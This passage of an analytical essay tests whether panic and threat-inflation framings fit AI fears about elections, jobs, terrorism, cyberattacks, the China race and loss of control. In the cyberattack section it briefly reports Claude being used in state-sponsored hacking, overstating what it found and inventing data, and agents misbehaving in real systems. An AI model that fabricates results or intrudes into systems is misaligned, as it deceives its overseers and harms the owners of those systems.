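The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that 2024 "was supposed to be the 'first AI election'". Experts expected a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, and intelligence officials pointed to foreign operations already trying AI tools. The American Prospect (2026) describes election officials, social media managers and AI developers preparing for an "AI apocalypse" that never came. A robocall in New Hampshire imitated Joe Biden's voice and told voters to wait until November to vote, but it had limited impact.

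Older methods of spreading false stories worked well enough without AI. Michigan Public (2024) reported that people in India and elsewhere spread many false stories with "cheapfakes", ordinary videos edited to mislead. Much of the AI material was memes that hardly anyone would take literally. Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College told PolitiFact that traditional formats were still more effective, and that accounts with large followings used AI less.

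The forecast for 2024 was therefore wrong, as the panic cycle would predict. It was not clearly threat inflation, because that is measured against expert judgement, and many of the people who made the forecast were those experts. Even the R Street Institute, which published Thierer's attack on the Sanders-Casar bill, thought that better tools might bring the harm in 2026.

The fakes did arrive in 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle, which implies only about $60,000 then. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an ad from the Republican Senate campaign committee in which the Texas Democrat James Talarico appears to speak to the camera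 in a video he never filmed. By early October, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had found that many AI-generated political ads did not disclose their use of AI.

Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), won his race. His victory is only weak evidence that the ads had no effect, because Republicans had a bad election generally and the ads could have lost him votes without changing the result. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which reports on a meeting of researchers held just before the vote, says that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remain open.

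Foreign operations also continued. In October OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, including material they had produced themselves.

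The forecasters were right that convincing fakes would become common, but they were two years early. So far nobody has shown that the fakes changed the result of an American election. The panic cycle explains the failed forecast of 2024 fairly well, but it does not explain why the warnings returned in 2026 with much more evidence behind them.

### Jobs

Some of the boldest predictions about jobs come from people who sell AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Such a prediction could also persuade employers that the product can replace staff, so it is reasonable to suspect marketing.

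Unemployment on that scale has not arrived, but researchers have found signs of trouble for young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that since late 2022, French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

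Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs that AI barely affects, so something else must explain at least part of the decline.

These results are more compatible than they seem. An employer who expects AI to do more of the work can stop recruiting beginners without dismissing anyone, which would hurt young people and leave total employment almost unchanged. The American and French comparisons account for a general slump, because one should affect exposed and unexposed jobs alike. But they do not rule out a slump that happened to hit exposed industries harder, for example if software companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

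Fears of job loss are easier to judge than fears of losing control of AI because some of the analysts who study jobs are close to disinterested. Central banks and statistics agencies neither sell AI nor campaign against it. The claim that AI is already causing mass unemployment is inflated when measured against their findings, but a graduate's worry about finding a first job is not.

None of the three framings explains the fear about AI and jobs well. People worry about their wages, a material interest that can be explained without a folk devil. According to the panic cycle, people should relax as they use AI, but young adults use it most and have become more pessimistic about jobs. It is too early to say whether Amodei's forecast is inflated, because it has until 2030 to come true and all three studies describe the effects of weaker models than those now on sale.

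### Terrorists and hackers

Officials and researchers have warned that generative AI could help terrorists spread propaganda, recruit followers, study targets and devise new methods of attack. Terrorists do use it for propaganda and translation, and it probably saves them time on research, but there is little evidence that it has given them abilities they lacked.

One reason is that terrorists usually choose tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA used a small timer that a Swiss company had designed to remind drivers about their parking meters. Al-Qaeda spent years on chemical, biological and radiological weapons without demonstrating a serious ability to use them. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill the Queen, and police arrested him there. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot he called his girlfriend, and the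 conversations may have encouraged him.

Claims that AI has already transformed terrorism fit a record of threat inflation, in which leaders have overestimated terrorists' use of technology. Tony Blair argued for invading Iraq partly because of the danger that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, but nobody has since confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

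A warning about future biological attacks is different if the people making it are honest about the uncertainty. Terrorists failed with biological weapons largely because they lacked skill and knowledge, and better AI models might supply some of both. So past failures are a weaker guide to the future for these weapons than for bombs or knives.

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed much more. RUSI's 2025 commentary compared fears of AI-driven attacks to two RAND analysts' 1993 announcement that "cyberwar is coming", and concluded that exaggeration was the real threat. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* described one such exaggeration. A report by MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security had claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, used AI. Security researchers dismissed the report, and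 its publishers temporarily withdrew it. The mistake was apparently assuming that any gang that had ever used AI also used it to write malicious software.

Infosecurity Magazine also doubted Anthropic's announcement that state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with people doing only 10–20% of the work. Critics complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others check the story. Anthropic admitted that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. The magazine argued that such errors would keep people in charge of attacks, and that AI companies could cut off any hackers they noticed.

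By late 2026 the argument that AI was too unreliable to be dangerous had failed. Claude Mythos had exploited long-hidden software flaws, and misbehaving agents had entered real computer systems. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had restricted access to findings about weaknesses in encryption, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026).

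Outsiders cannot check findings that the companies keep secret, and Brito and Watkins made the same complaint about cyber warnings in 2011. The companies' secrecy is easier to justify, since publishing the details could help attackers. What AI can do also differs from what criminals have done with it, and the 80% figure remains unfounded despite the Mythos findings. But the sceptics' 2025 doubts about AI's capabilities are now out of date.

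### The race with China

Governments and companies raise the alarm about China more than the public does, and they use it to justify different policies. Trump cites China as a reason not to slow down. Amodei cites it as a reason for democracies to stay ahead while they agree on common limits. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees cited it in arguing against buying Chinese AI. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

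The chairs' evidence is about American companies' dependence on Chinese models. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted Chinese models that anyone can download, because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs warn that removing them later would take years. This is a reasonable concern about supply, and legislators can check it by asking companies which models they use. The evidence does not show that China leads in AI, since the strongest public models in December 2026 come from American companies and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind.

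China's government appears to have similar worries. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Each government can cite the other's precautions as proof of hostile intent, much like the circular reasoning that Kaufmann found in the case for the Iraq War.

A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI soon improves itself very quickly, a possibility that also divides people over loss of control. Without such rapid improvement, a country that is slightly behind can catch up, as companies do when a competitor releases a better product. Politicians who dismiss superintelligence as fantasy therefore have less reason to treat a short Chinese lead as a disaster, though they can still fear ordinary military or commercial losses.

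Of the fears on the list, this one has the origin that best fits threat inflation, because officials and executives spread it and it supports policies they already want. It is harder to establish whether they exaggerate. Kennedy claimed there was a missile gap, and his own defence secretary found none when he looked at the intelligence, but much of what governments know about Chinese AI is secret.

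### The fears compared

Fear of losing control of AI is closer to a risk scare than to a moral panic, though it involves some of the hostility found in moral panics. The table compares it with the other fears.

| Fear | Moral panic | Technology panic cycle | Threat inflation | How the evidence has moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to children from chatbots | Partly | Partly | No | From general warnings to documented cases; the effect on most users is unknown |
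| Election deepfakes | No | Partly | No | The 2024 forecast failed; fakes were common by 2026, with no proven effect on results |
| Job loss | No | No | Only the boldest claims | Signs of harm to young workers, but no mass unemployment |
| AI-assisted terrorism | No | No | Mostly | Little change |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | No | No | Partly, but less than in 2025 | From disputed reports to demonstrated capability |
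| A rival state's lead | No | No | Partly | American companies still lead; Chinese models are in wide use |
| Loss of control | Partly | No | Some warnings | Agents have misbehaved outside laboratories |

The framings fit best where a fear resembles the cases that scholars built them from. Moral panic theory and the panic cycle best fit fears about children and elections, because both grew largely out of studies of young people and new media. Threat inflation best fits fears of a human enemy where governments hold much of the evidence, as they did with Iraq. Job loss resembles neither group of cases, which helps explain why all three framings fit it poorly.

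How well a framing fits a fear is little evidence of the size of the danger. The fear for children resembles a classic moral panic more than any other fear in the table does, but the harm also has identifiable victims. Sceptics who relied on the resemblance alone would have dismissed a fear that has some of the best-documented cases behind it.

Several fears changed category between 2023 and 2026. Fears about harm to children and cyberattacks became much harder to dismiss, and fears about job loss somewhat harder, mainly because more people used AI and it became more capable. Deepfakes spread as predicted, but their effect on voters remained unproven. A sceptic could have been right about each of these fears in 2023 and wrong by 2026 without having reasoned badly.

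AI-assisted terrorism keeps its place in the table, but this judgement depends on there having been no serious attack that clearly relied on AI. A single such attack would be enough to change it.
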